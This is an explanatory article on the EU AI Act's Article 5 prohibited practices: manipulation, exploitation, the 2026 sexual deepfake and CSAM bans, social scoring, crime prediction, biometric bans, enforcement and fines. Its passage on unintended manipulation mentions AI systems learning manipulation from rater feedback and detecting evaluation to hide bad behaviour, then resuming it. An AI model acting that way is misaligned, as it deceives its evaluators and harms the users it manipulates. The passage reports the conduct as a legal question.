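# The EU AI Act's bans on unacceptable AI practices (Article 5)

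## What Article 5 bans and how it is enforced

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles set out what companies and public bodies must do before they sell or use certain AI systems. Article 5 bans ten ways of selling or using AI, which the Act calls prohibited practices. They include social scoring, the mass collection of faces from the internet for recognition databases, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The other two, on AI-made intimate images of real people and on child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026.

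### The reason for an outright ban

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level have no special requirements. Chatbots and some other systems are subject to transparency rules, so a chatbot's users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, test the system and document it. The Act bans systems at the fourth level, unacceptable risk, whatever precautions their providers take.

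Recital 28, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, justifies the bans on the grounds that these practices contradict the EU's values (human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy, the rule of law) and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), usually called the Guidelines, make the stronger claim that these practices violate rights and values "by their inherent nature".

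Each ban in Article 5 applies only under certain conditions. For example, software that reads emotions from faces is prohibited in an office but classed as high-risk in a shop. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the conditions in each ban are cumulative, so a system that does not meet all of them is not banned. It adds that most systems that avoid a ban through an exception will count as high-risk. The duties for this kind of high-risk system do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

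### Whom the bans bind

The Act's definitions determine who can break Article 5 and when. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them in their current form. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity.

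"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the supplier's own use, which includes a company that builds a tool only for itself. The Act does not define "use", but the Bundesnetzagentur explains that, under the Guidelines, the term covers any use or deployment of the system after either event.

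If a Californian company sells emotion-reading software to a call centre in Lyon, and the call centre uses it on its staff, both break Article 5. The company is a provider that has placed the system on the market, and the call centre is a deployer that uses it. The Act binds providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU.

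### The ten bans

| Point in Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same threshold of significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
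| (ba) | Generating realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | 2 February 2025 |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
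| (e) | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | 2 February 2025 |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, outside three exceptions | 2 February 2025 |

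Profiling, in point (d), is automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Remote biometric identification, in point (h), means recognising people by comparing their face, gait or another bodily feature with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Point (h) is the only ban that covers use alone, so selling the software does not break it. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine bans because it merges points (ba) and (bb).

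### Face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Point (e) covers the making of a facial recognition database, even if no one has searched it yet. Under the Guidelines, scraping is untargeted when a tool collects whatever faces it finds without looking for particular people. Obeying a website's opt-out file is no defence, because it does not make the scraping targeted. It is also no defence that people posted the photographs of themselves, because posting them is not consent to appear in a recognition database.

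The ban's main limit is that it leaves out databases that nobody uses to recognise people, such as image collections for training AI models, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This limit may be hard to enforce. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's summary, the ban applies whenever a database *can* be used for facial recognition, even if that is not its sole purpose, and a large enough collection of scraped portraits could presumably be used that way with some extra work.

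Lawmakers worried that emotion recognition is unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and recital 44 refers to "serious concerns" about the technology. Lawmakers also worried about the power that employers have over workers and schools have over pupils, which is why point (f) covers only the workplace and the classroom. Examples from the Guidelines include a call centre that uses webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, and a system that monitors whether students are paying attention.

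Point (f) has an express exception for medical or safety reasons, which covers therapeutic uses. The Guidelines also exclude fatigue and illness, which they treat as physical states rather than emotions, and limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data from a person's face, voice or other bodily or behavioural features. On that reading, software that guesses an employee's mood purely from the wording of emails would fall outside the ban. Point (f) does not mention biometric data, and nothing in its text requires this limit, so a court could take a different view.

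Biometric categorisation means assigning people to groups by their bodily features without identifying them. Point (g) bans it only where the system categorises people individually and by an attribute on the point's list. Age and gender are not on that list, so the ban does not cover an advertising screen that picks adverts by the viewer's apparent age. It does cover a social media platform that infers users' sexual orientation from their photographs to target adverts.

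A system also falls outside the legal definition of biometric categorisation if it is a strictly necessary technical accessory to another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on a product on screen. The main exception allows providers and deployers to label or filter datasets of biometric data that they acquired lawfully. Article 5 adds "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which could mean that the police may categorise biometric data in general. The Guidelines and the Bundesnetzagentur read it more narrowly, as extending the exception for labelling and filtering to police datasets.

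### General exclusions

The Act, including Article 5, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. If a security service also uses its system for ordinary police work, the exclusion does not cover that work. Pingen (2025) reports in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Guidelines interpret these exclusions narrowly.

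The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that in-house development is excluded, but the Guidelines count supply for a company's own use as putting into service, which the Act covers. A firm that gradually starts to rely on its own prototype will therefore come under the Act at some point, and the Forum wants the Commission to clarify when.

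A private individual who uses AI for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer, but the company that supplied the tool still has duties as a provider. The Act exempts open-source developers from many other duties, but not from Article 5.

### How the list came about

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Parliament's version added the bans on face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Its ban on emotion recognition also covered policing and border control, but negotiators dropped that part in the political deal of December 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify and delay other parts of the Act. The version that became law in July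 2026, as Regulation 2026/1744, also added points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5.

### The Guidelines and their critics

Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidance on the prohibited practices. The Commission published draft guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines would be formally adopted, and become applicable, only after translation. All the official language versions have been available since 29 July 2025.

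The Guidelines set out how the Commission interprets Article 5, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The examples in the Guidelines are indicative, since each case needs its own assessment. The Guidelines still matter in practice because they are meant to help the authorities that enforce the bans, and because there is little other guidance until the Court rules.

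Lawyers gave the Commission's Guidelines a mixed reception. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) noted that the "long-awaited" Guidelines arrived late, but credited them with clarifying terms that the Act leaves undefined, including "use" and "national security". PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* was more critical. Article 5(1) refers only to placing on the market, putting into service and use, without mentioning providers or deployers, so it is uncertain whether the bans also bind others in the supply chain. The Guidelines refer to providers and deployers throughout but do not settle the question. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the February 2025 text also does not cover the two bans added in 2026.

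### When enforcement began

Sources disagree about when enforcement of the bans begins. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives 2 August 2025 as the start of regulators' powers and market surveillance. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the enforcement rules.

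Article 113, which sets the dates chapter by chapter, mostly supports the Commission's account, but the August 2025 date is wrong for market surveillance. Chapter II, which consists of Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025. Chapter VII, under which member states designate their authorities, and Chapter XII, on penalties, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113 sets no special date for Chapter IX, on market surveillance, so that chapter applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. It contains the procedure by which an authority evaluates a system and orders its correction or withdrawal. For one year, the Act provided for fines, but its main procedures for finding and stopping violations did not yet apply.

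The bans still had legal force in the meantime. The Commission described them as directly applicable from 2 February 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that affected people could rely on them in national courts, for instance to seek an injunction. The Act gives no express right to damages, so individuals have less reason to sue.

### Who enforces the bans

Three sets of authorities enforce the bans. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind the big chatbots). It also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. National market surveillance authorities supervise nearly everything else. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions'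 privacy watchdog, supervises the AI that those institutions use.

The 2026 amendments made the AI Office's competence exclusive, with exceptions including systems provided by police forces and border authorities. This exclusive competence covers deployers only when they belong to the same corporate group as the provider. For example, if an unrelated employer turns a big AI company's chatbot into a banned tool for reading its staff's emotions, the national authority deals with the employer. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess the matter, and the Office must reply within four months.

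A national authority that finds a violation orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and accept binding commitments from a company instead of issuing a finding against it. It can also impose periodic penalty payments on a company that will not cooperate. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines.

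### The fines

Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a business, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit is the higher one for businesses with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €140 million.

For small and medium-sized enterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than 250 staff), the cap is the lower of the two figures, not the higher. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of at most €700,000. The 2026 amendments gave a similar concession to small mid-caps, the next size up, but only for lesser violations, so a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks Article 5 still faces a cap of €35 million. When setting a fine, an authority has to weigh the gravity and duration of the violation, whether it was intentional, and any fine that another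 authority has already imposed for the same conduct.

Public bodies face lighter penalties than companies. Each member state decides whether and how much its own authorities can be fined, and fines on EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million.

### The record

Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* reported when the bans took effect that member states had until August 2025 to designate their regulators. But in May 2026 the European Commission wrote that the national authorities "are still in the process of being designated". Governments the Commission consulted said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans were working.

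Enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the next day, announced an online tool for complaints about providers under the AI Office's supervision and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It mentioned no investigation, decision or fine under Article 5, and it told member states that enforcement would depend on authorities that were "properly designated and adequately resourced". The Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. National authorities must report to the Commission each year on the prohibited practices they found and the fines they issued.

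Article 5 leaves other EU prohibitions intact, so regulators can also use older laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that data protection authorities had already acted against some of the listed practices under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. In January 2026, seven months before its powers over prohibited practices began, the Commission used another of its digital laws to open a formal investigation into risks from generative AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

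## Manipulation, exploitation and the 2026 ban on AI-made sexual images

Points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1) protect people's decisions from manipulation and exploitation. Points (ba) and (bb), which lawmakers added in 2026, address harm that doesn't depend on a decision by the victim, such as when someone makes a fake nude image of them.

### The test for manipulation

Point (a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

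1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The purpose or the result of these techniques is a material distortion of how people behave. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
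4. Significant harm to that person, another person or a group follows, or is reasonably likely to follow.

The Future of Privacy Forum counts the causal link between technique, behaviour and harm as a fifth condition, because the Guidelines analyse it separately.

The Act does not define these techniques. In its Guidelines, the European Commission describes subliminal techniques as influence that people are not aware of, such as images flashed too quickly to register. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, often by taking advantage of cognitive biases, and people may be unable to resist them even when they notice them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and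 kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

The Guidelines borrow from EU consumer law for the third condition. An authority has to prove only that the technique was capable of changing people's behaviour, not that it did. The authority considers the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets, but if the manipulation is tailored to one person, it may consider the effect on that person instead. AI systems can tailor manipulation to a single user, so a test based only on the average member would miss some of the worst cases.

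The Act does not define significant harm either. The Guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and the factors to weigh include its severity, the number and vulnerability of the victims, and whether the damage is lasting. Bruises and passing discomfort normally fall below the threshold. Psychological harm can build up slowly, as when a companion app imitates human emotion and makes its users dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. Providers are not responsible for harm whose causes they could not foresee or control, for instance when a user becomes depressed because of events in their own life.

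### One chatbot, two outcomes

The Guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. Suppose the chatbot is open about this aim, bases its advice on preferences that users can see and change, and tries hard to persuade them to exercise. The law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, lists personalised recommendations with transparent algorithms and user controls as an example of lawful persuasion. The chatbot uses no banned technique, so it doesn't meet the ban's second condition and remains legal, however persuasive it is.

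Now suppose the same chatbot uses individual users' weaknesses to push them to train without rest or water. Some will predictably do so when they otherwise would not have, and one may have a heart attack. All four conditions hold. According to the European Commission, a provider that took no appropriate precautions has broken point (a), even if it intended none of this.

A third chatbot in the Guidelines uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which is legal under Article 5 because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Hidden influence alone therefore does not breach point (a). If a company had its chatbot secretly argue against users' views on economic policy, the aim of distorting behaviour might satisfy the third condition even if opinions barely changed, but so small a change would hardly count as significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited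 AI Practices*, another law firm's summary, mentions fake phishing emails that teach staff about cybersecurity, which are legal for the same reason. It also mentions companion apps that try to be engaging without manipulating anyone. Such apps may be hard to distinguish in practice from ones that make their users dependent.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, point (a) applies even if no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must. It covers a system that learned to manipulate because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation earned it better ratings from the people whose feedback trained it. It also covers learned deception, such as when a system detects that it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission bases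 this reading on the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions implicit objectives, so the purpose can be the system's own.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Guidelines do not explain how to tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation, and to a provider, everything a system learns without being told to is incidental. Most cases will probably depend on the provider's precautions. A court could also find the whole reading too broad, since the Guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of Article 5 because its fines are high.

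### Exploiting vulnerable people

Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability stemming from someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The ban applies if the exploitation materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that offers a child digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. CMS mentions two more examples from the Guidelines: a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products, and an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes.

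The list of vulnerabilities is closed and does not include grief or loneliness, so a chatbot that exploits a recently widowed office worker would have to meet the stricter test in point (a) to be banned.

### The 2021 draft and its critics

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much narrower. Point (a) covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and only physical or psychological harm. Point (b) covered age and disability but not poverty. The Council extended both bans to unintended effects and added social and economic situation to point (b). Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which includes financial loss but excludes lesser injuries. Parliament also wanted point (b) to cover people's personality traits, but the final text leaves them out.

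Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that the draft would catch very little, because manipulation often does its damage gradually, with no single event serious enough to cross the threshold, and because the draft counted only harm to individuals. The final text partly addresses these objections by including harm to groups and, in recital 29, harm that accumulates over time. But it also raises the threshold from harm to significant harm.

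Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, drew on cognitive psychology to argue that the draft should take account of other ways of influencing people, such as gradually changing their preferences, and treat lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The final text covers a wider list of techniques, as they wanted, but it doesn't treat lost time or autonomy as harms. An app that wastes thousands of hours of someone's time is therefore probably legal under Article 5 unless it also damages their health or finances.

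*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez and colleagues, 2023) proposed the missing definition: a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. The Guidelines now use almost the same definition. It is very broad, since few people know how ordinary advertising works on them, so whether a technique is banned depends mostly on the harm threshold.

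### How the list was first extended

Article 112 obliges the Commission to check every year whether the list of bans needs changing. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review (*AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). X blocked Grok from undressing real people after an international outcry. The Commission told the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

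The European Commission finished its review on 20 May 2026. It set two conditions for adding a ban. First, a new or emerging AI practice must undermine EU values or Charter rights and fall outside Article 5. Second, other EU legislation must not already address the practice.

Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to amend such a new list, and nine confirmed this in writing. One member state suggested banning AI systems for developing or spreading malware, but the Commission thought existing laws probably covered the risk. The main discussion with governments took place in May 2025, more than half a year before the Grok images, so it does not show how governments viewed sexual deepfakes after those images appeared.

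The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation in the summer of 2025. Just over 10% proposed new bans, for example on emotion recognition in migration. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list of bans, so the low figure is weak evidence of support for the list. Several respondents raised addictive design, and the Commission replied that points (a) and (b) already cover the most harmful cases.

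The European Commission reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database and examined about 30% of them more closely. Roughly two thirds of that subset, or about 750 incidents, involved practices that Article 5 bans or that might deserve a ban. The database draws mostly on media reports from around the world, so it can show that a harm occurs but not how common it is in Europe.

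Article 5 did not clearly cover sexual deepfakes or scams. The Commission concluded that points (a) and (b) do not apply to sexual deepfakes, because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The existing bans may cover scams if the financial harm is significant, and the Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret that requirement.

The review ended by noting a "potential regulatory gap" for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the Council were already closing it by adding the two bans to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed for other purposes. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who steered the Omnibus through Parliament. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

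### What the new bans cover

Point (ba) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has no harm threshold. A depiction counts as realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd or the body does not quite match the real one. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity, such as a new background.

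Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must cover the generation of the image itself, so consent to an original photograph is not enough. If a system's purpose is to make such images, its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown. Doctors may still use AI to depict a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

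Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. It makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning the person had a legitimate reason to handle the material. Recital 13 mentions criminal investigations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Without this exception, providers could hardly check whether their safeguards work. Its scope may vary between countries because it depends on national law.

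Paragraph 1a limits both bans. A provider breaks them in two situations:

- Generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

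A deployer violates the bans only by using a system to make such material on purpose. Accidental generation does not violate them, nor does lawful use of a system whose provider neglected its safeguards. Private individuals are not deployers, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a classmate look naked in a photograph does not violate Article 5, though criminal law may well apply.

### How much safeguarding is enough

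The "reasonable and adequate" standard matters most for general-purpose image generators, but it is arguably vague. A company that risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover cannot tell from these words how many prohibited images its filters are allowed to let through.

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. According to recital 14, this flexible standard helps keep the bans proportionate, since they restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A rule that allowed no failures would be clearer, but few image generators could comply with it.

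This reply is only partly convincing. "Sufficiently reduce" is no more precise than "adequate", and it is weaker than paragraph 1a, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The reference to the state of the art also means a filter that passes today may fail in a year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, pose a particular difficulty because a developer cannot easily fix copies that other people already have. According to Recital 12, the corrective measures a provider must take depend on how it released the system. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" sites, which link to nudification tools from pages about particular people.

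Shultz and colleagues base their argument on an audit of 200 websites, which they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. This count is broad, since only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while 22 appeared on gateway sites and many of the other results were leftover search entries. But the gateway sites do support the case for going beyond providers, because a page of links is not an AI system. Shultz and colleagues also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

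The bans took effect before the Commission had finalised its guidelines on them. On 2 December 2026 it published draft guidelines on the two new points, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The same day, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

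## Social scoring and crime prediction

Points (c) and (d) of Article 5(1) concern AI systems that rate people. Point (c) covers social scoring and restricts the consequences that may follow from a score. Point (d) bans certain predictions that a person will commit a crime.

### The test for social scoring

Like the ban on manipulation, point (c) covers selling, supplying and using an AI system. It applies when two further conditions hold together:

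1. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
2. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour or its gravity.

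Unrelated context and disproportionate treatment are alternatives, so either is enough.

Almost any AI rating of a person counts as an evaluation or classification. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, address, health and type of car. A characteristic is known if someone supplied it to the system, inferred if it follows from other information, and predicted if it is estimated from patterns. In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI score of an individual that this wording would leave out.

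The phrase "over a certain period of time" excludes little more than a one-off rating from a single context. It covers a migration authority's use of cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to work out who might abscond. The Guidelines exclude most scores of companies, and also the star ratings that passengers give to drivers, unless an AI system combines those ratings with other information to evaluate the driver.

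An authority treats someone unfavourably if it singles them out for a fraud inspection because of their score, even if no harm results. The score must play a sufficiently important role in the decision but need not be its only cause, so an official's signature does not exempt the decision from the ban. A provider can break point (c) before anyone has been treated unfavourably, if its system is capable of producing such treatment.

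Most cases will depend on the context and on whether the treatment is proportionate. In the Guidelines' example of disproportionate treatment, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents who volunteer too little or return library books late. By contrast, a car insurer may charge drivers more if their on-board devices record them speeding, provided the increase matches the risk. Scoring itself remains legal, and recital 31 expressly protects lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose. If a market surveillance authority investigates, the provider and the deployer must show that the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate.

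### The extension to private firms

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities. According to Genicot, the EU's data protection authorities suggested extending the ban to private companies. In their joint opinion of June 2021, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, they warned that social scoring "can lead to discrimination and is against the EU fundamental values", an objection that applies equally to companies and public authorities. The Council and Parliament accepted the suggestion. This was the only major amendment to the ban, which caused relatively little debate.

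The Guidelines accept that public authorities have particular power over people who depend on their services, but add that companies increasingly score people too, with similarly harmful consequences. In one example, a life insurer obtains a bank's data on people's spending and uses AI to decide whom to refuse or charge more.

The negotiators also dropped a recital that described social scoring as having a general purpose. The final text can therefore cover a score with a single, narrow purpose, such as detecting benefit fraud.

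### The comparison with China

European politicians have presented the ban as a rejection of China's social credit system. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said of social scoring that "China uses it to control individuals". China announced in 2014 that it would set up a system to rate citizens by their good behaviour, and the EU had this project in mind when it introduced the ban.

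Genicot, citing research by Séverine Arsène and by Daithí Mac Síthigh and Mathias Siems, points out that the system Breton described is far from fully implemented, contrary to most media accounts. He gives the example of a scheme that the city of Changsha proposed. Residents would gain points for giving blood, donating to the Chinese Red Cross or volunteering with the Communist Youth League, and lose them for traffic violations, criminal convictions or failing to pay their employees.

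The comparison with China explains why lawmakers wanted the ban, but it is a poor guide to what the ban covers. Changsha's plan resembles the Guidelines' example of the municipality and its library books. But adding and subtracting fixed points doesn't require AI, and Article 5 covers only AI systems, which must operate with some degree of autonomy. Such a scheme could therefore escape the ban, while a machine-learning model used by a European benefits agency has to pass the test.

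### A welfare-fraud score

The European Commission discusses a welfare agency that uses AI to estimate how likely recipients of household allowances are to commit fraud. In the simplest version, the system uses only data on income and household members that the agency lawfully collected to award the allowance. It evaluates people by their personal characteristics and, if the data cover several months, over a period of time. Recipients with high scores face an inspection, which is unfavourable treatment. The score is still legal under Article 5, because the agency uses the data in the context in which it collected them, and checking a claim is a proportionate response to a sign of error or fraud.

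Now the agency adds the nationality or ethnic origin of a recipient's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, and how the recipient behaves on social media or performs at work. The Guidelines treat these as data from contexts with no apparent connection to benefit fraud. The score now violates point (c), even if the inspections stay the same and nobody loses any money.

The agency could also break the ban even if it used only relevant data. If it stopped payments and demanded the money back whenever a score passed a threshold, without establishing that the recipient had done anything wrong, the treatment would probably be disproportionate. The Guidelines include a similar example, modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority cuts off families' benefits, demands repayment and denies them the usual debt arrangements. That authority also uses dual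 nationality to select suspects, so it fails both the context test and the proportionality test.

What makes data relevant is less clear. An internet connection might correlate with fraud in the agency's past cases, and a developer could argue that any variable that improves the prediction is relevant. Genicot expects banks to defend unusual credit data this way. The criterion in the Guidelines is an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose, which suggests that correlation is not enough, but the Guidelines do not address the developer's argument directly.

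### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

An ordinary credit score also evaluates people by their personal characteristics, and it can lead a lender to refuse them a loan. Under the Guidelines, such a score stays legal if it relies on income, expenses and other financial circumstances and complies with consumer credit law. The Consumer Credit Directive already forbids lenders from taking data from social networks or using specially protected data, such as health data. An agency that used unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan would break the ban.

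A legal credit score can become a prohibited social score if someone uses it for another purpose. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, landlords, employers and car insurers consult scores that credit agencies designed for banks. Genicot argues that the same practice in the EU could violate point (c), whatever the agency intended the score for.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided under the GDPR in December 2023, the Court of Justice considered whether responsibility for a score lies with the firm that calculates it or the firm that acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after buying her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, but kept the details of its method secret for business reasons. Although SCHUFA grants no loans, the Court held that the score itself was an automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR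 restricts. It reasoned that the lender relied heavily on the score and that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Guidelines apply the same reasoning to point (c), so a score can lead to prohibited treatment even if one organisation produces it and another uses it. A credit agency therefore cannot defend itself simply by saying that the lender makes the final decision. But the lender in *SCHUFA* used the score for its intended purpose, so the judgment does not settle whether an agency is also responsible when a landlord uses its score without its knowledge.

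People who suspect that a score relied on unrelated data may struggle to prove it. A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), should help them. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it entitles people to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated decision.

### SyRI and the French benefits score

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, largely because the system was too opaque to check. SyRI was separate from the tax authority's systems in the childcare benefits scandal, although the Guidelines mention both in the same footnote.

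SyRI might well have fallen under the ban in point (c), because it pooled data from different contexts and exposed people to investigation. The government could have argued that all the records were relevant to fraud. It did not disclose the risk model, so whether SyRI met the Act's definition of an AI system is also uncertain. That secrecy would weaken the government's case today because, under the Guidelines, an authority is expected to show which data its system uses and how it works.

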